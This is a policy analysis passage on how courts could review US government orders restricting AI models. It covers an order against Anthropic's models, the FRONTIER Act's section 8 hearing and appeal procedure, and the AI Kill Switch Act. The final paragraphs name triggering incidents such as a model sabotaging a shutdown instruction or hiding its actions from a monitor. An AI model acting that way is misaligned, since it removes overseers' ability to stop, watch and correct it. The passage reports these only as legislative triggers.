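Judges can use many of these tools without new legislation, but not if officials act informally or under a law that blocks the usual route to court. According to the Cato Institute, the claims about a security weakness behind the government's June order against Anthropic's models came from another private company. The institute also says that the government relied on verbal evidence and that no expert evaluation was reported, which would have left a court very little to review.

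The Center for American Progress (2026), in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, accepts that the order may have been legitimate and that presidents may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. It wants Congress to make any such restriction, whatever law officials use, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. The Cato Institute, which usually favours much less regulation than the Center, also wants public reasons, scientific criticism and a right of appeal.

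Disclosure and access to the courts would matter most, since every step in the invented case depends on a written reason and a judge who is allowed to read it. A congressional override would probably matter less, because the president can usually veto it. In 2019 Congress voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution.

Two bills from July 2026 would create a review process. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. In August one of its cosponsors wanted a committee to take it up in September, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will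 have to introduce it again. Section 8 would work like this:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the danger. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show the developer all the information behind the order and carries the burden of justifying it.
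3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, which applies reasoned-decision review. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

This is much better than what Anthropic had in June. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, says the due process "looks real". The developer sees the evidence, and the hearing provision has no exception for classified material. Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

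The bill still has several gaps. The Secretary can choose who conducts the hearing. Courts can't review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except for claims that the section itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A claim that a particular order punished a critic doesn't clearly fit that exception. The June restriction lasted 19 days, so under this bill it could have ended before any judge examined the danger.

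Officials also don't have to prepare a technical assessment before making a finding unless the Secretary has already published methods for one. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any. Officials could also avoid section 8 altogether by giving a different reason for a restriction, such as foreign espionage. A judge would then have to decide whether that was the real reason.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* adds that the bill provides no money and gives the new office no power to demand documents from developers. An agency that can't get the developer's own test results will have weaker evidence when a court reviews its restrictions.

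The other bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary would first have to determine that an incident had occurred outside structured testing, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut it down. The developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

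The agency in the invented case couldn't use this power, because its only evidence is a test. An order under this bill would be easier for a judge to review, since deciding whether an incident happened doesn't require a forecast. But officials can't act until an incident occurs, although some of the listed incidents, such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor, need not hurt anyone. The bill requires a "proportionate" response but sets no expiry date for orders. It also sets no standard of review, so the D.C. Circuit would have to decide how much to defer.
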